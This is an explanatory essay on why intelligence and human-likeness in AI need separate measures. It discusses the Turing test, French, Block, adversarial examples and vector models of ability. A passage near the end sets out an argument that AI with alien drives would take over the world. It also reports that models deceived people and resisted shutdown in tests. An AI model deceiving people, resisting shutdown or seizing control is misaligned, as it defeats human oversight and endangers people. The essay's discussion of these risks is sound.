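# Intelligence and human-likeness as separate measures of artificial minds

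## What do "human-level" and "human-like" mean?

People compare artificial intelligence (AI) with themselves in capability and in resemblance. To compare capability, researchers give a system and people the same tasks and see which does better. Resemblance covers such things as whether the system gives the answers people give, makes mistakes where they do, or passes for a person in conversation. In everyday speech, people confuse the two, because a listener who hears "as intelligent as a human" tends to picture something like a human. The argument at issue is that capability and resemblance are different quantities and need separate measures.

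A pocket calculator does sums faster and more reliably than any person, but nobody mistakes it for one. A chess engine, which picks its moves by searching through possible continuations of the game, can beat the world champion. It resembles a human player in following the same rules, but it examines far more positions than any person could.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a machine of the opposite sort. Its chatbot was given a persona prompt, an instruction that tells a model to play a particular sort of person. The character was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old, "always very chill", who kept most replies under five words, left off full stops, and neither had wide knowledge of the world nor pretended to. One model that played the character was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a large language model, meaning a system that learns from vast amounts of text to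 produce text of its own. The prompt gave GPT-4.5 no new ability and told it to hide some of the ability it had, yet judges took it for human far more often with the prompt than without.

Which of the three is the most capable depends on which tasks count. The calculator is hard to beat at arithmetic. A working definition of intelligence that fits most uses of the word is success across many tasks, including tasks that are new to the system. By that definition, the calculator and the chess engine have very little intelligence, despite each being superhuman at one task, and the language model has a good deal more. The definition is provisional and is tested later in this report. It doesn't specify which tasks to include or how much weight to give each, and *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) gives a reason to expect difficulty in deciding: researchers borrowed the word "intelligence"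 from ordinary language, where it never had a settled meaning.

### Matching people and resembling them

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calls a system human-level when it matches or exceeds human accuracy on a task. It calls a system human-like when its judgments show the same patterns as human judgments, with similar errors, similar uncertainty, and a spread of answers similar to that across a population of people.

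A made-up quiz shows that a system can be human-level or human-like without being both. Suppose people typically get eight questions out of ten right and fall for tricks in the last two. A system that also scores eight but misses the two easiest questions is human-level on this quiz, but its errors are unlike people's. A second system falls for both tricks and also misses two questions that many people find hard. It scores six, which is below human level, but its errors look human.

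Suppose sixty people in a hundred judge an act permissible and forty judge it wrong. A system that always answers "permissible" agrees with the majority but fails to reproduce the spread of answers. If it always answers with full confidence, it also fails to reproduce the uncertainty of a person who leans towards "permissible" without being sure. Such a question may have no correct answer, in which case there is no accuracy to match and "human-level" has no clear use. Ying and colleagues think resemblance to humans matters most for questions like this, including those about moral permissibility, social appropriateness and humour, but they note that copying human mistakes could do harm in proving theorems or predicting the structure of proteins.

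The two comparisons therefore require different data. To check for human level, a researcher needs an answer key and the score people get. To check for human-likeness, the researcher needs to know what people answered to each question, including their wrong answers, and how sure they were.

Ying and colleagues define human-likeness as resemblance in behaviour, but their example of a system that is human-level without being human-like solves mathematical problems correctly by methods foreign to human thought. If such a system gave the same answers as people, with the same mistakes and hesitations, their definition would count it as human-like whatever its methods. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* defines human-like intelligence as thinking by processes comparable to those of humans, and human-level intelligence as thinking as well as humans do. On both accounts, either can occur without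 the other, but a system could be human-like on one account and not on the other. It is therefore safest to use "human-level" to mean performing as well as people do on a stated task or set of tasks, and "human-like" to mean resembling people in a stated respect, whatever the level of performance.

### How high is "human level"?

Human performance varies, so whether a system is "human-level" depends on which humans it is compared with. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, specialists in the relevant field average about 70 per cent. A system that scored 60 per cent would do worse than the specialists but presumably far better than most people, so it would be equally fair to call it human-level or not.

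*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes tying each score to the whole distribution of human performance instead of to a single point such as "average person" or "expert". The proposal divides ability and knowledge into 18 dimensions, each with its own scale. Nearly everybody succeeds at level 0, and about one person in $B^5$ succeeds at level 5, where the researchers set $B$ from the results of people who took several tests. If $B$ were 10, level 5 would mark what one person in 100,000 can do. A system's level in an ability therefore indicates how many people could do the same. The quality of the scale depends on the sample of people used to set it, and the researchers acknowledge that their own sample is specific and biased.

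A second difficulty appears when "human-level" covers every ability at once. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, describes human-level AI as AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do. It notes that if this means being at least as good as a human at each mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than a human at many of them. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, explains that if a machine's skills develop independently and at different rates, the others will have passed human level long before the slowest reaches it. She observed that any "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been far better than people at arithmetic. A machine that is "human-level" in this sense would therefore be closer to extremely superhuman than to the equal competitor the phrase suggests.

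The argument assumes that a machine's skills develop unevenly, and would fail for a machine whose abilities all improved together. So far, machines' skills have developed unevenly. Computers could calculate better than any person long before they could hold a conversation.

Under a looser standard, a machine is human-level when it is competitive with a human overall, even if it exceeds humans at some skills and lacks others. AI Impacts finds this standard hard to pin down. If the criterion is being worth as much as a worker, some microscopes count as superhuman, because companies will pay more for them than for a person. Cost also complicates the term, since a machine that does a person's work for ten billion dollars a year is human-level in one common sense but useless as a replacement for an employee.

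None of these senses requires the machine to resemble a human. AI Impacts notes that people who speak of human-level AI do not usually mean AI that is indistinguishable from a human. The definition it reports from expert surveys in 2016 and 2022 explicitly excludes resemblance. That definition is met when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and respondents were told to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury.

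### Turing's imitation game

The best-known test of machine intelligence measures only how closely a machine resembles a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but quickly gave it up. Answering it would require defining "machine" and "think", and if the definitions came from ordinary usage, the answer would come from something like an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He looked for a clearer question to replace it.

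Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one based on a party game. In the game, a man and a woman sit in a room apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator puts questions to both, receives typed answers, and must decide which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, and the woman tries to help the interrogator choose correctly. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, he has a man play against the machine. In the version now known as the Turing test, gender plays no part, and a judge converses with hidden partners and decides which is human.

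Typing the answers keeps voice and appearance out of the test, which in Turing's view draws a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw no sense in penalising a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions. Questions and answers can cover almost any field of human endeavour, so the interrogator may ask for a sonnet and then turn to chess. He also envisaged using several interrogators and counting their right and wrong verdicts. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

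The specimen dialogue in the paper shows how the game rewards both ability and resemblance to a human. Asked for a move in a simple chess ending, the player takes 15 seconds and finds the checkmate. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, though the correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error there, but he later explains that a machine would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose because its "deadly accuracy" would give it away. A good player therefore has to be able to find the checkmate while also seeming likely to get the sum wrong.

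Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, considers those mistakes essential because he reads the test as aiming at average human behaviour, not exceptional intellect. He separates "artificial intelligence" in what he takes to be Turing's sense, the modelling of ordinary minds, from "artificial smartness", the modelling of correct and exceptional performance. For example, normal people try to spell perfectly and fail, so a convincing imitation of a normal person has to misspell the words that people misspell. He concluded that models such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass, because their users want correct answers and nobody needs a machine that makes mistakes. His reasoning holds up better than this forecast. Jones and Bergen reported passes in the same year, but their models passed reliably only with the persona prompt, which told them to be terse and to know little.

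Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a test of humanlikeness and not a direct test of intelligence. They suggest that in 1950 intelligence may have looked like the biggest obstacle to seeming human, which would explain why Turing used one test for both. This is a guess about his reasoning, but a plausible one. If a lack of intelligence is what gives a machine away, then testing whether it seems human is a fair way to detect that lack. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called this objection very strong. He answered that nobody need worry about it if some machine could play the imitation game well.

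### Acting humanly and acting rationally

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make an early form of this separation in their widely used AI textbook. They sort the aims of AI research by whether the researcher cares about a system's thinking or its behaviour, and by whether success means fidelity to human performance or meeting an ideal standard. They call this standard rationality and describe it loosely as doing the right thing. The two distinctions combine into four approaches.

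| | Standard: human performance | Standard: rationality |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Thinking humanly: build models of how people reason and check them against psychological evidence | Thinking rationally: draw correct conclusions by the rules of logic and probability |
| **Behaviour** | Acting humanly: pass the Turing test | Acting rationally: act so as to achieve the best outcome, or the best expected outcome under uncertainty |

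The left-hand column covers human-likeness, with process in the upper row and behaviour in the lower. The right-hand column, rationality, is close to capability but not quite the same as "human-level", because rationality can be judged without reference to humans. For example, one can ask whether a chess move was the best available without knowing what any person would have played. "Human-level" also concerns success at a task, but it uses human performance to mark a point on the scale.

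Russell and Norvig report that most of the field chose to pursue acting rationally, and that AI researchers have put little effort into passing the Turing test. They compare this to flight, which succeeded when inventors stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. Engineering texts, they add, do not define the goal as a machine that flies so much like a pigeon that it fools other pigeons. Some researchers did aim for human-likeness. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were not satisfied with correct solutions from the General Problem Solver, an early AI program, and compared the steps of its reasoning with those of human subjects solving the same problems. Others at the time argued that an algorithm did well at a task and was therefore a good model of how people do it, or the reverse. Russell and Norvig say that both AI and cognitive science advanced faster once researchers separated the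 two claims.

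## Can one be inferred from the other?

An algorithm can do a task well without doing it as people do. Whether the same is true of whole minds depends on whether intelligence and human-likeness imply each other. If every intelligent machine had to be human-like, and every human-like machine had to be intelligent, one measure would serve for both. People often reason as if this were the case. They take a machine's strangeness as a sign that it can't think, or its familiar manner as a sign that it can. They treat one absurd mistake as proof that a capable-looking system has no general intelligence, and they guess at a machine's motives from how clever or how alien it seems. Each of these inferences has some merit, but none is a proof.

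### From unlike a human to unintelligent

Turing knew that his imitation game favored humans over machines. Slow and inaccurate arithmetic would immediately give away a man pretending to be a machine, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. A machine that thought in its own way might lose the game for a similar reason. Turing replied that this objection doesn't matter if some machine can play well. His reply makes passing sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so losing doesn't show whether a machine is unintelligent or just thinks differently from a human.

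The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, made the point with a parable. On a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals, two philosophers try to define flight. "Moving through the air" includes a thrown pebble, "staying aloft" includes clouds and balloons, and "having wings and feathers" includes penguins, so they devise the Seagull Test instead. One radar screen tracks a real gull and another tracks the candidate machine, and the philosophers may run any experiment they like. They certify that the machine flies if they can never tell which screen is which, but they add that failing proves nothing. The test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it tests only for flying as a Nordic seagull does, so helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds fail it too, and perhaps only gulls from that island would pass.

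French argued that the Turing test is just as narrow, even though the players only type, because an interrogator can ask what he called subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on unconscious associations built up over a lifetime. In his example, the interrogator first gives a panel of people a standard psychological task in which they decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. People recognise "butter" faster after "bread" than after "dog", because they have learned from experience to associate bread with butter. The next day she gives both hidden players the same task and picks as human the one whose times are closer to the panel's averages. To pass, a machine would need to know how strongly people associate any two concepts, and French saw virtually no way to learn this except by living as people do.

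If a critic objects that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence, the interrogator can switch to questions that look entirely intellectual. One is to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal. Another is to rate "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star. No dictionary lists these words, but English speakers hear "ugly", "snugly" and "cuddly" in "Flugly", so they tend to agree that it suits the bear and not the star. Ordinary words work as well. French would rate dry leaves about 4 out of 10 as hiding places, which nobody could work out from a definition of dry leaves.

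Forbidding such questions wouldn't help, because French thinks they can't be separated from the questions that a test of intelligence needs. Categorizing things and drawing analogies are central to intelligence, and both rely on the same web of associations. A strict ban would leave little more than questions like "What is the capital of France?" The body also still affects typed answers, although Turing had hoped that typing would keep it out of the test. French imagines someone exactly like other people except that her eyes are on her knees. Riding a bicycle, wearing long trousers and getting down a crowded corridor would be different for her, so her associations would differ too. A patient interrogator could therefore pick her out, even though nobody thinks that the position of the eyes has anything essential to do with intelligence.

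French grants that intelligence needs some web of associations beneath conscious thought. Concepts have no sharp edges. Shoes don't normally count as food, for example, but they can for someone who has gone ten days without eating. A system without loosely overlapping concepts would have to store every attribute of every category for every context, which he thinks may be impossible. Any intelligent machine would then arguably be human-like in having such a web, but French sees no reason why its associations should match ours, and his interrogator's questions test only whether they match.

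French also predicted, probably wrongly, that no machine without a human life would pass. A decade later, French (2000) still held that the ordinary test was too hard for anything but a physical, social and behavioural copy of a human. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a disembodied computer could use statistical information to answer subcognitive questions appropriately. Language models learn from text written by people who have ridden bicycles and hidden in leaves, and Jones and Bergen's models passed without having done either. Their success doesn't fully refute French, because his interrogator has a panel's averaged answers and is harder to fool than a judge who only chats. Even if his prediction were completely wrong, the inference would still not hold. If a machine can pick up human associations from text, human-likeness is easier to achieve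 than French thought, but a machine that never picks them up may still be intelligent.

The prediction matters more for inferring intelligence from human-likeness. French agreed with Turing that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent, and he expected such a machine to have experienced the world as people do. If a machine can pass without that experience, his view that passing shows intelligence needs other support.

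### From human-like to intelligent

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, had already described a machine that would converse like a person and have no intelligence at all. His starting point is that a typist can produce only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour. From all of these, a very large team with a very large grant picks out the ones that read as a conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine how a definite person would answer, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine then works as follows:

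1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.
4. This goes on until the hour is up.

The machine answers anything the interrogator types with a sensible reply that a programmer chose in advance. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by repeating each one's moves against the other.

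Block argues that a machine with general means of learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, just as people do even though their parents helped to produce it. When the lookup machine makes a clever pun, by contrast, somebody on the team had already thought of that pun for that conversation. Block uses this difference to answer the objection that, by his reasoning, the intelligence of any machine would belong to its programmers.

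Block thinks an intelligent machine need not think as humans do. He imagines that people trade with Martians, enjoy their films and write for their journals, and that psychologists then discover that Martian minds run on quite different mechanisms from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. In his view, intelligent beings need not all produce behaviour in the same way, but some ways, such as looking it up, rule intelligence out. Human-like behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee intelligence.

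Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, whereas this report's working definition is success across many tasks, including new ones. His machine is a problem for that definition too, because it would do as well as Aunt Bertha on any typed test of up to an hour. Only the condition about new tasks excludes it, since its programmers have foreseen everything the interrogator could type, but a tester who saw only the replies couldn't know that.

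Nobody could build the table, however. If the interrogator chose among only 1,000 sentences at each turn and the hour had room for 30 exchanges, the programmers would have to provide for $1{,}000^{30} = 10^{90}$ conversations. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, quotes Block's 1995 concession that the machine is logically but not physically possible. She also cites Drew McDermott's reply that such a table might be computationally equivalent to a very clever program. Block's example still defeats a definition of intelligence as human-like conversation, because a definition has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. It has much less force against the view that human-like conversation is evidence of intelligence.

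In 2001, the philosopher James Moor defended the test in this second way, as an inductive test. He rejected the common reading of it as an operational definition, on which "intelligent" would simply mean "passes the test". In a 1976 paper that Proudfoot quotes, Moor explained that he believes another person thinks because thinking is part of the theory that explains what that person does. He saw no reason why he couldn't come to know about a computer's thinking in the same way.

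How good the evidence is depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{intelligent})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not intelligent})}$$

The more often unintelligent machines pass, the smaller the ratio and the weaker the evidence a pass provides. Block gives a reason to worry that they might pass often. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, a version of which takes only two hundred lines of code, imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords such as "father" and turning the user's own phrases into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But people who set out to probe ELIZA were rarely fooled for long, and Moor counts a pass as good evidence only when the test is rigorous.

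Someone who treats a pass as evidence can also withdraw the verdict on learning that the machine is a lookup table, as the chess player's admirers would on learning his method. A failure is only weak evidence of stupidity, because an intelligent machine with foreign associations would probably fail French's questions too.

Proudfoot argues that Turing linked being intelligent more closely to seeming intelligent. In 1948 Turing wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. She concludes that he thought of intelligence as some philosophers think of colour. Something is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions, and a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. The restriction to the actual world rules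 out Block's lookup table.

If being intelligent meant being able to fool average interrogators, a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent by definition. But if interrogators became more suspicious, the same machine could stop counting as intelligent without having changed. People may accept that colour depends on observers in a similar way, but someone who asks whether a machine can solve a new problem is asking about the machine, not its interrogators.

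### From strange errors to no general intelligence

Machines often reveal that they are machines by making a mistake that no person would make, and people are quick to take such a mistake as evidence that the machine lacks general intelligence. The same inference would often be sound for a human. An adult who can't count to ten probably can't do algebra, because the two abilities tend to go together in people.

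Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that nobody should expect the same pattern in machines. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a broader range of goals and environments. In their terms, a being has "familiar intelligence" to the degree that it thinks like humans. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within a single field.

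Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it in ways people don't notice. Critics have taken these "adversarial examples" to show that classifiers never learn what a dog or a strawberry is. In reply, Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the altered pictures that people can't see. The mistakes are therefore systematic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that humans fall for optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to a being immune to them, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence.

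I think this reply is right about general intelligence but too lenient about the classifier. Consistently using features people can't see isn't the same as having the concept of a dog. If the task is to label what people see, a wrong label is a failure, even if it has a systematic cause.

 What it can't support is a verdict on everything else that the system does.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same caution to success. Language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, but even if scores on such puzzles correlate with wider abilities in people, they may not in machines. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a machine has broad abilities, just as a silly mistake doesn't prove that it lacks them.

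Their claim is only that odd errors prove nothing "on their own", and they don't say how many errors would count. Their definition of general intelligence as success over a broad range of goals and environments suggests that the importance of a failure depends on how much of that range it affects. How the tester found the failure therefore matters more than how silly it looks. If a tester tries a million altered pictures before one fools the system, the tester has shown that failures exist, but they may be as rare as one in a million even among pictures designed to cause them. If the tester instead draws 100 tasks at random from a range fixed in advance, a single failure would suggest a failure rate that is probably below about 5 per cent. Forty failures would suggest a rate of roughly 30 to 50 per cent, however strange each failure looked.

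Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that nobody can list and weigh all possible goals and environments without being arbitrary, so there is no natural point at which failures add up to a lack of general intelligence. Yet they call chess machines narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". A critic can apply the same standard and count failures against a system's general intelligence when they lower its standing on nearly every reasonable choice of tasks and weights. Without some such condition, one could excuse any failure by appealing to strange intelligence.

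### From intelligence or strangeness to motives

An intelligent machine may not have human-like motives, even though intelligence seems to need motives of some kind. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, report that the need for motives has become widely accepted since Antonio Damasio's work in the 1990s. But they also criticize researchers for often confusing human intelligence with human psychology more broadly, and they hold that nobody knows how human-like a general intelligence's psychology has to be. They think a machine with a human-like psychology would probably fear death. This doesn't mean that every intelligent machine would, since some might have quite different motives.

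Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect motives of quite another sort, and they expect them to be fatal. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, sets out the core argument of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* roughly as follows:

1. AIs built with anything like current techniques will end up with a tangle of alien drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour in training.
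2. What such an AI most wants will be a world that is basically worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind will be able to take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. So if people build superintelligent AI with such techniques, it will take over and create a world that is basically worthless by human standards.

The argument requires only that the machine have drives that diverge from what people value and enough power to fulfill them, not that it be malicious.

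Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at the AI company Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity, doubts the first step. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with natural selection, which favoured genetic fitness but produced humans who want other things. Carlsmith points out that natural selection couldn't have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because until recently humans had no concept of it. Language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human writing before developers begin to shape their behaviour, which he thinks makes these concepts more likely to influence their motives. If he is right, the resemblance comes from the training material, and an equally intelligent machine trained on different material might not have it.

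He also thinks that pessimists read the evidence selectively. If they count a model's bizarre behaviour as evidence, they should also count its good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. When he wrote, models had deceived people and resisted being shut down in tests, but mostly for goals people can understand, such as completing a task. He warned that this could change fast. He also agrees with much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say, and expects the motives of AIs built with current techniques to remain alien in important ways.

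Carlsmith's main objection is that disaster doesn't follow even if an AI's motives are alien. He accepts that an AI which pursued long-term outcomes with all its power would need exactly the right motives. Alien motives would fail that standard, but so would human-like motives with a small flaw, so resemblance to people wouldn't make such an AI safe. Carlsmith would rather build AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to go rogue. These AIs need motives about actions, such as an aversion to deceiving people. Such motives needn't rest on human concepts as long as they hold in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. He compares such an AI to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use even though it misclassifies some altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

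Carlsmith understands Yudkowsky and Soares to agree that a machine of this kind is the better aim for now, but to believe that attempts to build it will fail as well. The dispute is therefore about whether an alien mind's restraint would hold in situations unlike those in its training. The comparison with classifiers is weakest here, because people can survive many mislabelled pictures but might not survive one lapse by a very powerful machine. Carlsmith himself says that alien motives are harder to predict in new cases, and that relying on them in machines smarter than humans seems extremely dangerous. He treats strangeness as a reason for alarm, but not as proof that the machine will do harm.

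A machine that thought as people do would bring a different danger. People understand one another largely by consulting their own minds. Someone who sees a neighbour set out with an empty shopping bag can guess what she will do if the shop is shut. This works badly on a mind with a different make-up, and its past behaviour may be little help once circumstances change. A human-like machine would be easier to understand, but its owners could copy it thousands of times, enlarge it and let the copies share what they learned, which they can't do with a person. It might soon be far more intelligent than people while still thinking in a human way.

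These cases show that intelligence and human-likeness are logically independent, since a being can have either without the other, and that neither determines what the being wants or whether it is safe. The two may still be correlated in practice, just as height and weight are logically independent but taller people are usually heavier. Language models acquire much of their ability and much of their human manner from the same human writing, so the two could well rise together over some range and diverge beyond it. How closely they are correlated has to be measured.

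## Can a mind be described by a size and a direction?

To study how closely intelligence and human-likeness go together, researchers need a way to represent both. One proposal is to describe a system's intelligence as a vector, or arrow, whose length represents how much intelligence it has and whose direction represents what kind. Two arrows can have the same length but point in different directions, so in this model a machine could have as much intelligence as people but of a different kind.

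The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2026), in *Complementary Intelligence*, argues that any type of intelligence must have a direction as well as a magnitude. He draws on the history of AI, in which researchers repeatedly got a computer to do a task that people did well, then saw that the computer did it differently. Human chess players, for example, follow only a few lines of play but judge positions better than a program does. DeepMind's early game-playing systems practised each Atari game for the equivalent of 38 days, while a person usually learns one in under an hour.

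Togelius pictures each approach to AI as a separate arrow, and human intelligence as another. He uses this to explain why the standard for "real" AI keeps changing. Researchers choose a point on the human arrow, describe it in only one or a few dimensions, and build something that reaches it. They then discover that they got there along a different arrow, so they choose a new point.

He considers it "actively harmful" to ask whether humans or machines are more intelligent. But the lengths of arrows can be compared, so he still has to answer people who ask when AI will surpass human intelligence. He replies that it did so long ago at calculating, factual recall and many other things. In another sense, he says, it never will, because no machine is likely to have exactly the human arrow, and progress along one arrow may be small when projected onto another. He would rather have researchers look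 for kinds of intelligence that people lack, such as the ability to make sense of Wi-Fi reflections.

Togelius is right that machines have passed people at particular abilities, but his "never" doesn't follow. A machine whose arrow points in a different direction could still be better than people at everything they can do. He seems to accept this possibility, because he says people don't want an AI that has all their capabilities and is better at all of them.

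The idea that minds differ in more than amount is much older. The philosopher Aaron Sloman described a "space of possible minds" in a 1984 paper, which the science writer Philip Ball (2022) quotes in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman wanted to describe minds by what they can and can't do. He expected the space to be "not one-dimensional, like a spectrum", and to have gaps and sharp divisions. Those are hard to represent with a size and a direction, since both can change by any amount.

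The writer Kevin Kelly came closer to Togelius's picture in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He complained that technical people treat intelligence like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end. He suggested that minds are more like symphonies, which also differ in pitch and melody. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, though it is worse than people at many other things. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Togelius does not go that far, because he still gives each mind a magnitude. Neither of them specifies which abilities make up the space or how to measure an angle in it.

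### From scores to an arrow

The standard way to turn the metaphor into a measurement is to start from an ability profile, a list of a system's scores on several abilities, and to treat the scores as the coordinates of a point. The arrow runs from zero to that point. With two abilities and a profile of $(x, y)$, Pythagoras's theorem gives the arrow's length, which is the size:

$$\text{size} = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$$

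The angle $\theta$ between two profiles, $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, shows how far their directions differ:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{x_1x_2 + y_1y_2}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + y_1^2}\,\sqrt{x_2^2 + y_2^2}}$$

An angle of zero means the two systems have abilities in the same proportions, even if one scores higher overall. If no score is negative, the angle can't exceed 90 degrees, and it reaches 90 only when each system scores zero on everything the other can do. Each additional ability adds a term to the sums.

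Suppose a tester counts how many puzzles a system solves and how many words it recalls from a list, and records the words in tens. A human who solves four puzzles and recalls thirty words has the profile (4, 3), whose size is $\sqrt{16 + 9} = 5$. System B solves three puzzles and recalls forty words, so its profile is (3, 4) and its size is also 5. The cosine of the angle between the two profiles is $(4 \times 3 + 3 \times 4)/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$, so the angle is 16.3 degrees.

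System A, at (8, 6), has twice the human's size and the same direction. System C, at (5, 0), has the human's size, but its direction is 36.9 degrees from the human's because it recalls no words. System D, at (5, 2), is slightly larger than the human and its direction is 15.1 degrees from the human's, so by this measure it is a little more human-like than System B.

Now suppose that the tester records single words instead of tens. Nobody's performance has changed, but every memory score is ten times as large.

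| | Profile, words in tens | Size | Angle from human | Profile, single words | Size | Angle from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | (4, 3) | 5.0 | 0° | (4, 30) | 30.3 | 0° |
| A | (8, 6) | 10.0 | 0° | (8, 60) | 60.5 | 0° |
| B | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 16.3° | (3, 40) | 40.1 | 3.3° |
| C | (5, 0) | 5.0 | 36.9° | (5, 0) | 5.0 | 82.4° |
| D | (5, 2) | 5.4 | 15.1° | (5, 20) | 20.6 | 6.4° |

B is now closer to the human than D is, so their order has reversed. B has also become larger than the human, and D has become smaller.

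The choice of abilities matters as much as the units. Suppose the tester goes back to measuring recall in tens of words but splits the puzzles into word puzzles and number puzzles, and everyone's score on each kind equals their earlier puzzle score. The human's profile becomes (4, 4, 3), with a size of 6.4. B's size is now 5.8 and C's is 7.1. C still can't recall any words, but it now counts as more intelligent than the human, only because the tester gave puzzles two places on the list.

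Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same objection to any attempt to combine abilities into one score. Model X might give a system an intelligence score of 3.56, but there will always be an about equally plausible Model Y that gives a very different score. Using an arrow's length as the score is one such model. The arrow's angle is arbitrary for the same reason, so adding a direction doesn't make the size less arbitrary.

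A tester could try to remove the problem of units by dividing each score by the spread of human scores for that ability. If people typically differ from the average by one puzzle and by ten words, then one puzzle and ten words would count equally. But any ability on which people hardly differ would then dominate the result, because a small gap in performance would be many times the human spread. An ability that no human has, such as Kelly's example of memorizing every word on six billion web pages, has no human spread to divide by. The usual way of standardizing scores also subtracts the human average, which would put the average human at zero, with no size and no direction.

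The tester could instead multiply the scores rather than find the arrow's length. The human and B then tie whether the tester counts words singly or in tens, and D always comes slightly behind them. But C gets zero, however many puzzles it solves, and splitting the puzzles in two would still change the order. So a ranking by size can be independent of units, but it still depends on choices about what to count.

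Togelius's own picture of all possible minds also depends on units. He imagines a sphere in many dimensions, where every intelligence at its maximum magnitude reaches a point on the surface. Multiplying one ability's scores by ten would stretch the sphere into something more like a cigar, and nothing in the picture determines which units make it round.

Togelius uses projection to explain why progress in one direction may count for little in another, but projection also has an odd result. The projection of one arrow onto another is its size multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. With words counted in tens, C's projection onto the human arrow is $5 \times 0.8 = 4$, less than the human's 5. If C learns to solve ten puzzles instead of five, its projection becomes 8, so it is further along the human's direction than the human is, even though it still recalls no words.

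### Does a single scale still work for large gaps?

A still leads the human after the change of units because A is better at both abilities. The computer scientist Ed Felten relied on this kind of lead in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, his reply to Kelly. A baseball centre fielder needs several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Felten had no doubt that every major-league centre fielder was better at the job than he was, because they were all far better than him at each of those skills. He argued that one mind can likewise be more intelligent than another by being superior in every dimension, even if no single number sums up intelligence.

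This answers Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but it covers few real cases. One reader pointed out to Felten that people know what skills a centre fielder needs much better than they know the components of intelligence. The longer the list of abilities, the less likely that one mind is better than another at all of them. Felten expected machines to surpass people gradually, in one dimension after another, and thought that machines and people might each keep some advantages for quite a while.

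In 2025, users of the forum LessWrong argued about whether a single scale can be useful in the meantime. The post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* objected to the familiar charts that place animals, humans and AI on one line. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could write code and dozens of languages, but it produced 401 words when the writer asked for exactly 269. The writer couldn't imagine any upbringing that would give a person this mixture of skills, and concluded that people and AI don't fit on a one-dimensional scale.

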